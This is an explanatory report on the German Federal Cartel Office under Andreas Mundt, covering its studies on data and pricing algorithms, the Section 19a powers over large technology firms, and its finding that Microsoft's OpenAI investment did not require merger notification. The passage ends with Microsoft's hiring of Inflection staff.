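# Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt and competition oversight of AI partnerships

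## The authority, its president and the early studies on data and algorithms (2009 to 2020)

The Bundeskartellamt, or Federal Cartel Office, is Germany's national competition authority. Based in Bonn, it applies the German Competition Act (Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen, GWB) by prosecuting cartels, reviewing mergers and acting against powerful companies that abuse their position. Over the past decade, a growing part of its work has concerned data, algorithms and, most recently, artificial intelligence. In 2023 it found that German law did not require notification of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, largely because of rules that were already in place by 2017.

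Andreas Mundt, a lawyer born in Bonn in 1960, has been the authority's president since 2009. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *President & Vice President* page, he started in 1991 at the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs, in a task force for the new eastern states, and then worked on labour and social law for the parliamentary group of the liberal Free Democratic Party for seven years. He joined the authority in 2000 and worked on banking cases, then became head of its international unit in 2001 and of its general policy division in 2005. From 2013 to May 2025 he also chaired the steering group of the International Competition Network. Its members, competition authorities from around the world, agree on common practice but cannot bind one another.

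Decision divisions decide cases in panels of three, and the president cannot instruct them. D'Kart's *Adventskalender 2026* (2026), a farewell post for Mundt on the competition law blog of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, calls the office odd because its holder is sole ruler of the authority but has no say over its most important decisions. It points to international work, the media and the setting of new themes as the president's other sources of influence. So when Mundt warns in public about the power of AI companies, he is stating a policy view. A division has to decide from the statute whether a particular deal needs clearance.

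### When a deal comes under merger control

German law offers two ways of dealing with a powerful company. Abuse control covers the conduct of dominant firms, which may not, for instance, refuse to supply a rival with something indispensable. The authority can prohibit such conduct once it has shown that the firm is dominant. Under merger control, companies must notify the authority of a deal and may not complete it until the authority has cleared it. This applies only if the deal is a "concentration" and also meets a legal threshold; otherwise the authority has no general power to demand a notification.

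Section 37 of the GWB, Germany's competition act, lists what counts as a concentration. A company can create one by buying all or a substantial part of another company's assets, gaining control of it, or reaching 25 or 50 percent of its capital or votes. The last and least demanding category covers any other link that allows a company to exercise a material competitive influence on another. An investor who buys 15 percent of a competitor and receives a board seat and access to its business plans can fall into this category. The investor cannot dictate decisions, but the competitor's managers will probably consider the investor's interests when they set their strategy.

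Under the EU Merger Regulation, a concentration requires a lasting change of control. Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence, typically the power to push through or block strategic decisions. An AI partnership, which usually consists of a minority investment and a set of related contracts, can therefore be a concentration under German law but not under EU law.

Noerr's *12th Amendment to the German Competition Act* (2026), a law firm's overview of the pending reform, sets out the turnover thresholds in force for a deal. The companies involved must together have a worldwide turnover above 500 million euros. One of them must have more than 50 million in Germany, and another must have more than 17.5 million there. A large group buying another company usually meets the two higher thresholds by itself, so the remaining question is whether the target's turnover in Germany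 exceeds 17.5 million euros.

A young company can be valuable long before its turnover reaches the merger control thresholds. The standard example was Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, announced in 2014 at 19 billion dollars. WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users but too little turnover for the deal to reach the German thresholds. There was also a more general worry about killer acquisitions, in which an established firm buys a start-up before it can grow into a rival. The ninth amendment to the GWB therefore introduced a transaction value threshold in 2017. It keeps the turnover tests of 500 and 50 million euros but replaces the 17.5 million test with two conditions: the deal must be worth more than 400 million euros, and the target must have substantial operations in Germany. The price replaces turnover as a sign of the target's importance, and the German operations connect the deal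 to the German market.

The ministry's original draft had a looser requirement of German operations, expressly covering targets that would only start doing business in Germany in the future. Noerr recounts that this extension was dropped during the legislative process. The threshold has so far required substantial current activity in Germany. An app with millions of German users can meet this condition even without revenue, but a research company with a high valuation and hardly any products on the market cannot. OpenAI was roughly in that position when Microsoft first invested in it.

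### Data and market power

In May 2016, while the ninth amendment was in preparation, the Bundeskartellamt and its French counterpart, the Autorité de la concurrence, published a joint paper, *Competition Law and Data*. *Competition Law and Data* examines when a company's collection of data gives it market power. In announcing the paper, the Autorité de la concurrence (2016) identified two central questions: whether competitors can easily obtain the data too, and whether the scale and scope of the data matter for competing.

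A large collection of data thus does not by itself give a company market power. One company's use of data does not prevent another from using the same data. A rival may be able to gather the same information from the same customers, or buy it from a data broker. If the benefit of additional data soon stops growing, a small firm can catch up. But if it keeps growing, the company with the most users learns the most, improves its product and attracts still more users. Internet search is the usual example. In its 2017 decision against Google over comparison shopping, the European Commission concluded that a search engine needs a certain volume of queries to be viable, both to detect changes in user behavior and to make its results more relevant.

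A company that holds such data can use them to shut rivals out. Most directly, it can refuse access, although European case law treats a refusal as abusive only in narrow circumstances, roughly where the data are indispensable for competing and the refusal would eliminate effective competition. It can also discriminate between customers. The 2016 paper cites the French case of Cegedim, a supplier of medical databases that refused to sell its main database to customers who used a particular competitor's software. Exclusive contracts with the sources of data can also shut rivals out, as can using customer data from a monopoly in a neighbouring market where competitors lack them. A company can also buy another one for its data, and whether an authority examines the purchase depends on the thresholds described above.

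The paper had no legal force, but the 2017 amendment added the same idea to the GWB by listing access to data relevant for competition among the factors for assessing market power. The government's memorandum on the bill went further and treated a company's ability to analyse data as a possible competitive advantage too.

### Algorithms and collusion

The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt turned from data to algorithms in their second joint study, *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), which deals mainly with pricing software. Such software was already common. In a European Commission inquiry of 2015 and 2016, 53 percent of the online retailers that responded tracked their competitors' prices. Two thirds of these used software to do it, and 78 percent of the software users then adjusted their own prices.

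The fear was collusion, which in economics means that firms keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding one another for keeping prices high and punishing any firm that doesn't. Software might make collusion easier, because a program that detects a rival's price cut and matches it at once removes the reason for cutting. It might also make collusion harder, for example by charging different customers different prices, which makes firms less alike and coordination harder to maintain. The authorities concluded that the net effect on the stability of collusion is uncertain and depends on the market.

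Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and concerted practices, both of which require some kind of contact between the companies. Parallel behaviour alone is legal, so a company may watch its competitors and adapt intelligently to what they do. Because legality depends largely on contact, the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt arranged their scenarios by where it occurs.

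In the simplest scenario, which poses no new legal problem, people have made an agreement and the software only carries it out. Their example is a British case in which two companies, Trod and GBE, sold the same licensed sport and entertainment posters on Amazon's UK marketplace and agreed not to undercut each other there. Sellers normally use repricing software to compete, but Trod and GBE configured theirs not to compete with each other. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority proved the infringement in 2016, mainly from e-mails. The software mattered for the penalty because it had made cheating on the agreement more difficult.

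The case is harder when competitors never speak to each other but get their pricing from the same consultant or software developer. The supplier may give them all the same formula or feed their programs from a common pool of confidential data. The competitors' liability depends on whether they knew of the supplier's anticompetitive acts or could reasonably have foreseen them. Prices do not have to be identical for there to be an infringement. In the Eturas case, about an online booking system for travel agencies, coordinating the discount alone could be enough.

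That leaves programs that arrive at high prices with no human contact. The evidence for this came from laboratory experiments in which researchers made simple learning programs compete against each other. Most used a technique called Q-learning. In every round, the program observes the latest prices, sets its own and collects a profit. It usually picks the price that has looked most profitable so far, but occasionally tries one at random to learn more. Over many rounds, it learns which pricing policy earns the most in the long run. In many of these experiments, prices ended up above the competitive level, though nobody had told the programs to collude.

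The authorities doubted that this would happen in real markets. In one experiment by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, the programs took 70,000 rounds on average to learn to collude. That would take more than 190 years for a shop that changes its price once a day, or about seven weeks for one that changes it every minute, if its customers reacted that fast. Profits may suffer while the programs learn, and a company might not tolerate that. Competitors who try to avoid this by training their programs against each other beforehand may already be in illegal contact. Most of the experiments also assumed few firms, stable demand and perfect information.

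However, relaxing these assumptions one at a time did not always make much difference. When Calvano and colleagues let the programs choose among 100 prices instead of 15, the extra profit from collusion fell only from 85 to 70 percent of what a perfect cartel would earn. Random shocks to demand reduced it only slightly, while the random entry and exit of a competitor reduced it significantly. Nobody had tested all the complications together, so the authorities left open whether self-learning programs would be likely to align their prices under real market conditions. This seems the right conclusion given what the experiments had covered by 2019.

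They also left two legal questions open. The first was what would count as communication between programs. It would be a clear case if two programs exchanged sensitive information over a private channel. But if a program briefly raised a price in the middle of the night, when nobody was buying, it would be difficult to tell whether this was a signal to a rival's program or an ordinary experiment. The second question was when a company is liable for what its program has learned. Some scholars would treat the program like an employee, making the company liable simply for using it. Others would ask whether the company had failed to take reasonable care over something foreseeable. The authorities did not choose between these views, but said that companies need to think about compliance when they use such tools. They saw no need yet to change the law.

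In 2018 the Bundeskartellamt made preliminary inquiries into Lufthansa, whose ticket prices had risen by 25 to 30 percent on average after the insolvency of its largest German competitor left it with a temporary monopoly on some routes. At one point the airline suggested that its pricing system had merely reacted to demand. The authority found that airlines set the parameters of such systems separately for each flight and also changed them by hand. In *Algorithms and Competition in a Digitalized World*, Mundt (2020) concluded that an algorithm does not relieve a company of its responsibility. But the market changed and the authority never opened formal proceedings, so nobody had to rule on the point. In the same article Mundt called collusion by algorithms alone "so far hypothetical".

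### What the papers missed about generative AI

Both papers appeared before generative AI was a commercial product, and some of their reasoning is now outdated. For example, the objection that learning takes too long depends on the program starting from scratch. A company can now set its prices with a language model that has already learned a good deal about markets in training.

The larger gap concerns computing power. In their 2019 study, the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt thought that algorithms might be losing some of their importance as a source of market power. Small retailers could buy pricing tools off the shelf, machine-learning frameworks had made AI easier to build, and cloud computing had reduced the financial risk of experimenting with demanding programs. This was right for retailers that want to use AI, but for a company developing a large model, cloud computing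 is a very expensive input that only a few suppliers can provide on the necessary scale, and some of those suppliers have also invested in the developers. The study's discussion of market power does not consider that kind of dependence. Mundt came closer to the problem in 2020, when he wrote that advanced machine learning is hardly imaginable without sufficient data and cited a German expert commission's view that firms facing "data-rich" rivals would be at a disadvantage, but he too was concerned with data rather than chips or capital.

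The French authority later produced its own studies of cloud computing, in June 2023, and generative AI, in June 2024. Both are listed in the *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets*. The Bundeskartellamt still used the joint work of 2019 as the basis for the conceptual part of a 2023 paper on algorithms for the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries. Its legal powers had changed sooner. Mundt's 2020 article already referred to a draft tenth amendment to the GWB, with special rules for companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets", and these rules became Section 19a of the act in January 2021.

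## The extended powers over five large technology firms (Section 19a, 2021 to 2026)

In March 2016 the Bundeskartellamt opened a case against Facebook over its use of personal data. In February 2019 it prohibited Facebook from combining user data from different sources without users' voluntary consent. The Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against large digital companies* lists the case among its landmark cases. Facebook appealed, and three courts, including the European Court of Justice, dealt with the case until July 2023. It ended in October 2024, when Facebook, by then renamed Meta, withdrew its appeal. Meta had by then agreed to measures that, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Review of 2024*, give users much better options for controlling how their data is combined. The federal government's report on its experience with Section 19a, *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen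 Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), puts the length of the case at eight years and seven months.

A digital market can tip towards a single company in much less time than that, and a later ruling may not bring the competitors back. The Bundestag therefore wanted the Bundeskartellamt to be able to act earlier and get a final judgment sooner. The *GWB-Digitalisierungsgesetz* (2021) added Section 19a to the GWB for this purpose, and the section came into force while the Facebook litigation was still going on.

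### Designation and prohibition

Section 19a divides abuse control into two decisions. The Bundeskartellamt designates a company as being of paramount significance for competition across markets, and can then prohibit it from engaging in particular conduct. It may issue both decisions together, but it cannot prohibit anything under Section 19a without a designation.

Section 19a applies only to companies with substantial business on networks or multi-sided markets, where a platform brings together different groups of users, such as buyers and sellers. The authority then considers in particular whether the company dominates any market, its financial strength and other resources, and its access to data relevant to competition. It also considers how far the company is vertically integrated or active on connected markets, and how much other firms depend on it to reach their suppliers and customers.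 None of these criteria has a numerical threshold.

Once it has designated a company, the authority can prohibit it from:

- favouring its own offers when it controls access to a market, for example by displaying them more prominently or pre-installing nothing else;
- obstructing other firms on markets to which it matters for access, for example by making it harder for them to advertise or to reach customers by another route;
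- hindering competitors on a market where it can expand quickly, especially by tying one of its services to another;
- using the data it has collected to raise barriers to entry, for example by offering a service only to people who let it combine their data from other services;
- refusing or hampering interoperability or the transfer of data, and thereby hindering competition;
- telling business customers too little about the extent, quality or success of what they pay for;
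- demanding disproportionate benefits for handling another firm's offers, such as data or rights that it does not need in order to display them.

The rule on tying is probably the most useful for new technology, because it applies even if the company does not dominate the market it is expanding into. Under ordinary abuse control, the authority might have to wait until the expansion has succeeded.

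The authority must show that the conduct falls under one of these headings, and the company must prove any objective justification it claims. Traditional abuse control does not reverse the burden of proof in this way, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Rules for the digital economy* page. Appeals go directly to the Federal Court of Justice, which examines the facts as well as the law, instead of starting at the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court.

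### The five designations and their expiry

The authority has designated five companies. The announcement dates below come from the Bundeskartellamt's *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024). The dates in the last column are approximate because the five years start only when a designation becomes final, meaning that the time for an appeal has run out or the court has rejected the appeal.

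| Company | Announced | Appeal | Five years end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 5 January 2022 | None | Early 2027 |
| Meta (Facebook) | 4 May 2022 | None | Mid-2027 |
| Amazon | 6 July 2022 | Rejected, April 2024 | April 2029 |
| Apple | 5 April 2023 | Rejected, March 2025 | March 2030 |
| Microsoft | 30 September 2024 | None | Late 2029 |

Amazon and Apple both argued that they were not really platform companies, Amazon because it was mainly an online retailer and Apple because it mainly sold hardware. The Federal Court of Justice rejected both arguments. *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, an overview on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, describes the Apple ruling of 18 March 2025 as building on the earlier Amazon ruling. The authority has to prove only that a company has the strategic and competitive means to harm competition, not that its conduct already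 does so or creates a concrete risk. The court also read "multi-sided" broadly enough to include an operating system, because it connects groups of users technically even if they buy nothing from each other through it.

The court sided with Apple on one point about data, holding that a company has "access" to data only if it can actually and lawfully collect and use them. This excludes data that stay on a customer's phone or that Apple stores in the cloud only in encrypted form. Apple still met the criterion because it had access to enough other data. Its practice of not combining individuals' data across its services made no difference, because the court considered which data Apple could use, regardless of how it used them.

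These rulings make designations fairly easy to defend, at least for companies of this size. They also mean that a designation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

Alphabet's designation will be the first to expire. As far as is publicly known, the Bundeskartellamt had not renewed it by early December 2026. Section 19a has no simplified procedure for an extension, so the authority would presumably have to repeat the whole finding. If it misses the deadline, it can still act against Google under the general rules on abuse, but without the reversed burden of proof. *Marktbefragung zu Googles Kartendiensten im Automobilbereich* (2026), a notice on a financial news site, reports that the authority was surveying the market in November 2026 about possible restrictions in Google's map services for cars. An investigation of that kind could easily outlast the designation.

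### Microsoft, the cloud and AI partnerships

The decision on Microsoft, dated 27 September 2024, matters most for AI partnerships. The Bundeskartellamt announced it on 30 September and published the full text on 9 December (*Decision and case summary in Microsoft Section 19a proceeding published*, 2024).

It started with Microsoft's older business, where the company has dominated PC operating systems for many years and has very strong positions in server operating systems and office software. Microsoft's products work together technically and cover a large part of what business customers need, which puts a competitor with a single product at a disadvantage. Microsoft has repeatedly used this base to grow quickly in other areas, such as video conferencing with Teams. Other software developers need their products to be compatible with Microsoft's and have to accept its conditions, even where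 it competes with them.

The authority then considered the cloud, where Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services are among the leaders. Microsoft has moved more and more of its products there and has built its AI assistant, Copilot, into many of them, which the authority also took into account. It further reasoned that Microsoft's position in the cloud enables it to form partnerships with highly innovative AI developers. Microsoft can sell access to their models on Azure and also build the models into its own software. The Bundeskartellamt named OpenAI as the example, ten months after finding that Microsoft did not have to notify its investment in that company.

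A partnership can therefore count as evidence of market power even if merger control does not apply to it. The authority only had to explain how access to OpenAI's models strengthened Microsoft's set of connected products. It did not need to decide whether Microsoft influenced OpenAI's strategy, or whether any clause in their contracts harmed competitors. The partnerships were probably not decisive, since after the Amazon ruling the findings on Windows, Office and Azure might well have been enough for a designation.

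Microsoft was already subject to the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has applied since May 2023 and which the European Commission enforces. Under the DMA the Commission designates "gatekeepers", mainly on the basis of turnover, user numbers and market value, and lists the services that make them important. The obligations then apply directly to those services, without a separate prohibition. In September 2024 Microsoft's list contained only Windows and LinkedIn, not Azure, Office, Teams or Copilot. Mundt justified the Section 19a designation by saying that it covers the entire company, so the authority could now stop practices that the DMA did not reach.

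Whether Germany needed its own rule had been disputed from the start. *Section 19a GWB as the German 'Lex GAFA'* (Bauermeister, 2022) asked whether it was a flagship project or an unnecessary step for Germany to take alone. Section 19a overlaps with the EU's gatekeeper rules, for instance on companies that favour their own services, and the Bundeskartellamt can use it against a gatekeeper only where it adds to the gatekeeper's existing obligations. The government argued in its 2026 report that Section 19a can cover services and practices that nobody foresaw when the EU drew up its list, and expected this to matter more as AI develops. That is plausible, and the Microsoft designation illustrates the gap, but it remains a forecast until the authority brings a case about an AI product.

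The DMA has not been especially quick either. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings, concluded two with fines and dropped one. In July it decided in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google ranks its own services more favourably in search.

### Conduct cases about data, bundling and prices

By the Bundesregierung's April 2026 count, the authority had opened four conduct proceedings under Section 19a and widened three older ones to include it. The case about Google's data processing was the most like the Facebook case. Google could combine personal data from its services in a way its competitors could not match. In October 2023 it committed to giving users a choice about this combining of data. The Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Alphabet/Google* says the commitment covers more than 25 services outside the DMA, including Gmail and Google Assistant. In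 effect, the authority extended an existing DMA obligation to the rest of Google's business.

Other cases concerned bundling. Meta had planned to require a Facebook account from anyone who used its Quest 2 virtual reality headset, but dropped the requirement after the authority intervened. Google offered carmakers its maps, app store and voice assistant only as a package, and paid them a share of advertising revenue if they installed no comparable services. After the navigation company TomTom complained, Google agreed in April 2025 to license the services separately. It also gave up contract terms that prevented business customers from combining its maps with other providers' maps. The commitments generally run eight years for cars and ten for the map platform, so they were meant to outlast Google's present designation.

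In February 2025 the authority objected to Apple's rules on tracking users for advertising. Apple requires other companies' apps to ask for an additional consent that its own apps do not need. In December 2025 the authority began asking market participants about commitments Apple had offered.

Only Amazon has received an outright prohibition. On 5 February 2026 the authority prohibited it from continuing to hide or remove independent sellers' offers on its marketplace when it considered their prices too high, except in extreme cases such as price gouging. For the first time, the authority also recovered the economic benefit of an infringement, which it put at 59 million euros. It based the decision on the ordinary abuse rules as well as Section 19a. The case drew considerable criticism because the authority seemed to be defending higher prices. The authority replied that Amazon competes with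 these sellers and should not control what they charge.

None of these cases is about a cloud service or a generative AI model, although those involving data and Google's voice assistant come close. But the authority has prepared for such cases by giving its seventh decision division express responsibility for cloud computing and AI, as part of a reorganisation announced in May 2025 (Bundeskartellamt, 2025).

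No conduct proceeding against Microsoft had become public by the middle of 2026. The Bundeskartellamt had not decided whether to open one when it announced the designation, and its *Proceeding against Microsoft* page notes that the designation involves no assessment of specific conduct. The main cases in the authority's annual report of June 2026 were against Amazon, Apple, Google, Temu and Vodafone, according to *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026). The law firm SZA's survey, *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026), also includes no Microsoft case.

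### How fast the instrument works

In January 2025 the trade publication Global Competition Review asked Mundt, in *A Q&A with Andreas Mundt*, about criticism that too much time passed between designations and results. He answered that one is never happy with the pace of investigations, but he did not think the authority was too slow. It had completed the Google designation in seven months, and none of the others had taken more than a year and nine months. Each required a qualitative assessment, not just a count of users. He added that the authority must be able to defend its decisions in court, and that cases under the DMA and in the United States also take time.

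Designations took less than a year and three months on average, faster than the two years the legislature had expected. But a designation by itself changes nothing for a competitor, so these figures are little help in judging the delay the interviewer had asked about. The completed conduct proceedings took another two years and two months on average. The government calls this an acceleration, and it is less than the two years and eleven months the authority needed to investigate Facebook. But when the time for the designation is included, the first case against a company may take longer than the Facebook investigation did, unless the authority works on both decisions at once, as it did with Google's data processing. Amazon's sellers waited three years and seven months from the designation to the prohibition.

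The gain is clearer in court, where Amazon's appeal took 21 months and Apple's took 23, compared with 53 months of litigation over Facebook's data. A designation can also support several conduct cases while it lasts. Both appeals concerned designations, though, and by April 2026 there was no experience with appeals against a prohibition. Those could well be harder, since the court will have to examine what a company did and how it justifies its conduct.

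### No duty to notify investments

Section 19a does not change which deals a company must notify, so the same merger rules apply to Microsoft's purchase of a stake in an AI developer as before its designation. The authority could examine Microsoft's later conduct. If, for example, Microsoft made the use of Office depend on an AI assistant, or made it difficult for other assistants to work with Office, the rules on tying and interoperability might apply. The authority has not accused Microsoft of either. Prohibiting such conduct would leave the investment in place.

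The tenth amendment also contained a separate power over future deals, in Section 39a. It allows the authority to order a company to report all its concentrations in certain sectors for three years, even those below the usual thresholds. The company must have a worldwide turnover above 500 million euros and a share of at least 15 percent of supply or demand in those sectors in Germany. There must also be objective indications that its future deals could significantly impede competition there, and the authority must first have conducted an inquiry into one of the sectors.

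An order of this kind would still not cover most AI partnerships. It applies only to targets with a turnover above 2 million euros, more than two thirds of it earned in Germany. A regional waste company might meet that test, but OpenAI, an American company with customers worldwide, falls far short of the required German share.

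## The Microsoft partnerships with OpenAI and Inflection (2023 to 2026)

On 15 November 2023 the Bundeskartellamt announced that Microsoft did not have to notify its investments in OpenAI. It had examined the partnership (case B6-34/23) without telling the public. The Bundeskartellamt's *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) dates the decision to 23 September. According to an analysis on LexBlog, a platform for legal blogs, the Bundeskartellamt was seemingly the first national competition authority to conclude that merger control did not apply to the partnership.

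### Why Microsoft did not have to notify its investment in OpenAI

The authority first asked whether there was a concentration and then whether the deal met a threshold, as it explained in its announcement, *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when it paid one billion dollars and gained access to OpenAI's technology through a wider partnership. The Bundeskartellamt assumed that Microsoft acquired material competitive influence over OpenAI, which counts as a concentration under German law, in 2019 or at the latest in 2021, when the two companies deepened their partnership. It did not have to choose between the dates because the rest of its analysis was the same for both.

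The authority then considered the transaction value threshold of 400 million euros. Microsoft's investment of a billion dollars was well above it, but OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany until 2023. In 2019 it was still mainly a research organisation, and it released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Microsoft therefore had no duty to notify the authority when it gained its influence. OpenAI's later growth could not create that duty retroactively, because the threshold applies to the target's position at the time of the deal.

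The authority still had to assess the investment of January 2023, when Microsoft committed several billion dollars more and the companies revised their contracts. If two companies already have a link that counts as a concentration, a further deal between them is a new concentration only if it substantially strengthens that link. The authority examined how the contractual and economic terms had developed and concluded that the link had not deepened in a way that mattered for competition. Without a new concentration, neither the size of the investment nor the number of ChatGPT users in Germany could make the deal notifiable.

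| Date | Microsoft's link to OpenAI | OpenAI's operations in Germany | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Invests $1 billion and probably gains material competitive influence | Not substantial | German operations |
| 2021 | Deepens the partnership and has this influence by now at the latest | Not substantial | German operations |
| January 2023 | Commits several billion dollars more | Become substantial in 2023 | A new or stronger link |

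Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI before OpenAI had users in Germany. If Microsoft had first invested in late 2023 and gained the same degree of influence, it would probably have needed clearance.

The finding on January 2023 is the most surprising of the three, given how much money was involved. The announcement does not describe the contract terms behind it. A likely explanation is that the legal test depends on influence rather than the sum paid. Investing more does not necessarily give an investor more influence if the managers already take its interests into account. Reaching 25 percent of a company's capital or votes is also a concentration in itself, but that rule may not have applied to the 49 percent stake that LexBlog attributed to Microsoft, because press reports generally described the 49 percent as a share of OpenAI's future profits.

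The Bundeskartellamt had found only that it had no power to review the partnership. It therefore did not assess, as a review would have required, whether the deal would significantly impede competition, for example by making it harder for other AI developers to reach customers. Its decision does not mean that it considered the partnership harmless. Mundt said in the announcement that AI could stimulate competition but could also help the large internet companies consolidate their power. He added that the authority would have to re-examine the case if Microsoft increased its influence on OpenAI.

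### The European Commission and the UK authority

Two days after the announcement, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped negotiate Altman's return and at one point offered to hire him and other employees who wanted to leave. The board reinstated Altman, and OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024. The German decision predated all of this, but the episode led the authorities in Brussels and London to look at the partnership more closely.

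The European Commission could review the partnership only if it amounted to what a spokesperson called "a change of control on a lasting basis". Influence short of control was not enough, however early Microsoft had acquired it. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) that the Commission had decided against a formal merger investigation. According to people familiar with the matter, it had concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. The Commission still planned to look at the investments as part of a broader examination of large technology companies' role in generative AI.

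UK law is closer to German law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguishes three levels of control, as it explained in its summary of the decision. The lowest is material influence (the ability to influence a company's policy materially). Above it are de facto control (the ability to control that policy) and full legal control. The CMA can review a deal that takes the buyer to any of these levels, including from a lower level to a higher one.

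Microsoft conceded to the CMA that it had material influence over OpenAI, according to heise online's *Microsoft & OpenAI*, and the CMA dated this influence to 2019. UK law normally gives the CMA only four months to act after a completed deal becomes public, so it was too late to review the original investment. The CMA could only ask whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not, although the company had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reported. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, said the finding was not a clean bill of health on competition.

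The CMA's review took 15 months. The CMA invited comments on 8 December 2023 but formally opened the inquiry only on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to its page on the *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Critics linked the outcome to the CMA's changed political environment. The law firm Macfarlanes points instead to the wide range of evidence, including large volumes of internal documents, and to material changes in the partnership during the inquiry. In early 2025, for instance, the companies amended their contracts to make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's data centres. The changes may well have helped Microsoft, since the CMA took the most recent ones into account.

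The Bundeskartellamt and the CMA agreed that Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI early and that only a later increase could bring the partnership under review. In the UK, Microsoft would have had to reach a higher level of control, while in Germany a substantial strengthening of the existing link would have been enough, even if Microsoft still did not control OpenAI. The Bundeskartellamt therefore had the most room of the three authorities to return to the case.

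### Changes in the partnership since 2023

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. At the same time it signed a new agreement with Microsoft, which the two companies amended in April 2026. The terms in the table come from announcements by Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2026), and the latest figure for Microsoft's stake comes from its annual report for the year to June 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a stage at which several of Microsoft's rights were originally due to end.

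| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | 32.5%, leaving out recent funding rounds | About 27% | About 25% at the end of June |
| Rights to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive until AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products extended to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Cloud services | Microsoft has right of first refusal to supply computing power | No such right, but OpenAI's API (its interface for developers) stays exclusive to Azure | OpenAI may offer all its products on any cloud, though they normally appear first on Azure |
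| Revenue sharing | Payments in both directions | OpenAI pays until experts verify AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying |

Most of these changes loosened the partnership. OpenAI can now buy computing power elsewhere and license its models to Microsoft's competitors. Since October 2025 it has also been able to develop some products with other companies, while Microsoft can pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A few changes tightened the partnership. Microsoft's rights now include models developed after AGI, and OpenAI can no longer end the revenue sharing by declaring that it has reached AGI. The 2025 agreement had already required an independent panel to verify any such declaration, and the 2026 amendment made the payments independent of OpenAI's technological progress.

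Business between the two companies has grown substantially. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. In October 2026 Microsoft reported about $10 billion for a single quarter, nearly 11 percent of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft's funding commitment is still $13 billion, the figure Bloomberg reported in April 2024, and Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of it by the end of June 2026.

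German merger control generally requires influence that comes with a stake in the company or a comparable position. OpenAI's $250 billion cloud contract with Microsoft would therefore probably not be enough by itself, even if it makes OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft, but it could matter in combination with Microsoft's shareholding. OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds makes it harder to argue that Microsoft's influence has grown.

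OpenAI's new corporate form is an ordinary type of company, and Microsoft holds about 25 percent of it, so the German rule on 25 percent stakes might apply. However, Microsoft calculates its stake "as converted", meaning as if all convertible rights had already become ordinary shares, so the figure does not establish how many votes it has. Even if Microsoft did reach 25 percent of the votes in October 2025, the exception for companies with an existing link would probably apply, unless the restructuring had substantially strengthened that link. This seems unlikely on the published terms, but it is possible if Microsoft gained voting rights that it had previously lacked. The extent of OpenAI's operations in Germany would hardly be an obstacle to a German review any more.

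As of early December 2026, no public record shows that the Bundeskartellamt has re-examined the partnership. In mid-2026 Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, still listed the German case as concluded on 15 November 2023, with no later event. The lack of a record is fairly weak evidence that nothing has happened, since the first examination became public only when it was over. The authority may have looked at the new agreements informally and seen no reason to act.

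Other competition rules continue to apply to the partnership. The Bundeskartellamt said in 2023 that it did not regard Microsoft and OpenAI as affiliated companies, so their cooperation had to comply with competition law. Companies in the same group can generally agree on prices or on who sells what, but Microsoft and OpenAI do not have that freedom. If they agreed not to compete for certain customers, for example, the authority could examine this as an agreement between independent companies. Microsoft's Section 19a designation also allows the authority to act against the company's own conduct. The authority has not publicly accused either company of an infringement.

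The authority gained a further power on 7 November 2023, a week before the OpenAI announcement. After an inquiry into a whole sector, it can impose measures on companies to remedy a disruption of competition, even if nobody has broken the law. These measures can include changes to a company's structure as well as its conduct. LexBlog expected the power to be particularly relevant for digital markets, but the digital inquiries it listed concerned online advertising and messenger and video services.

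### Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff

Inflection, an American start-up founded in 2022, had developed its own large language model and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's two co-founders for its new AI division. It also took on almost all the other employees, obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's model and entered into financing agreements. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which continued to exist as a separate company.

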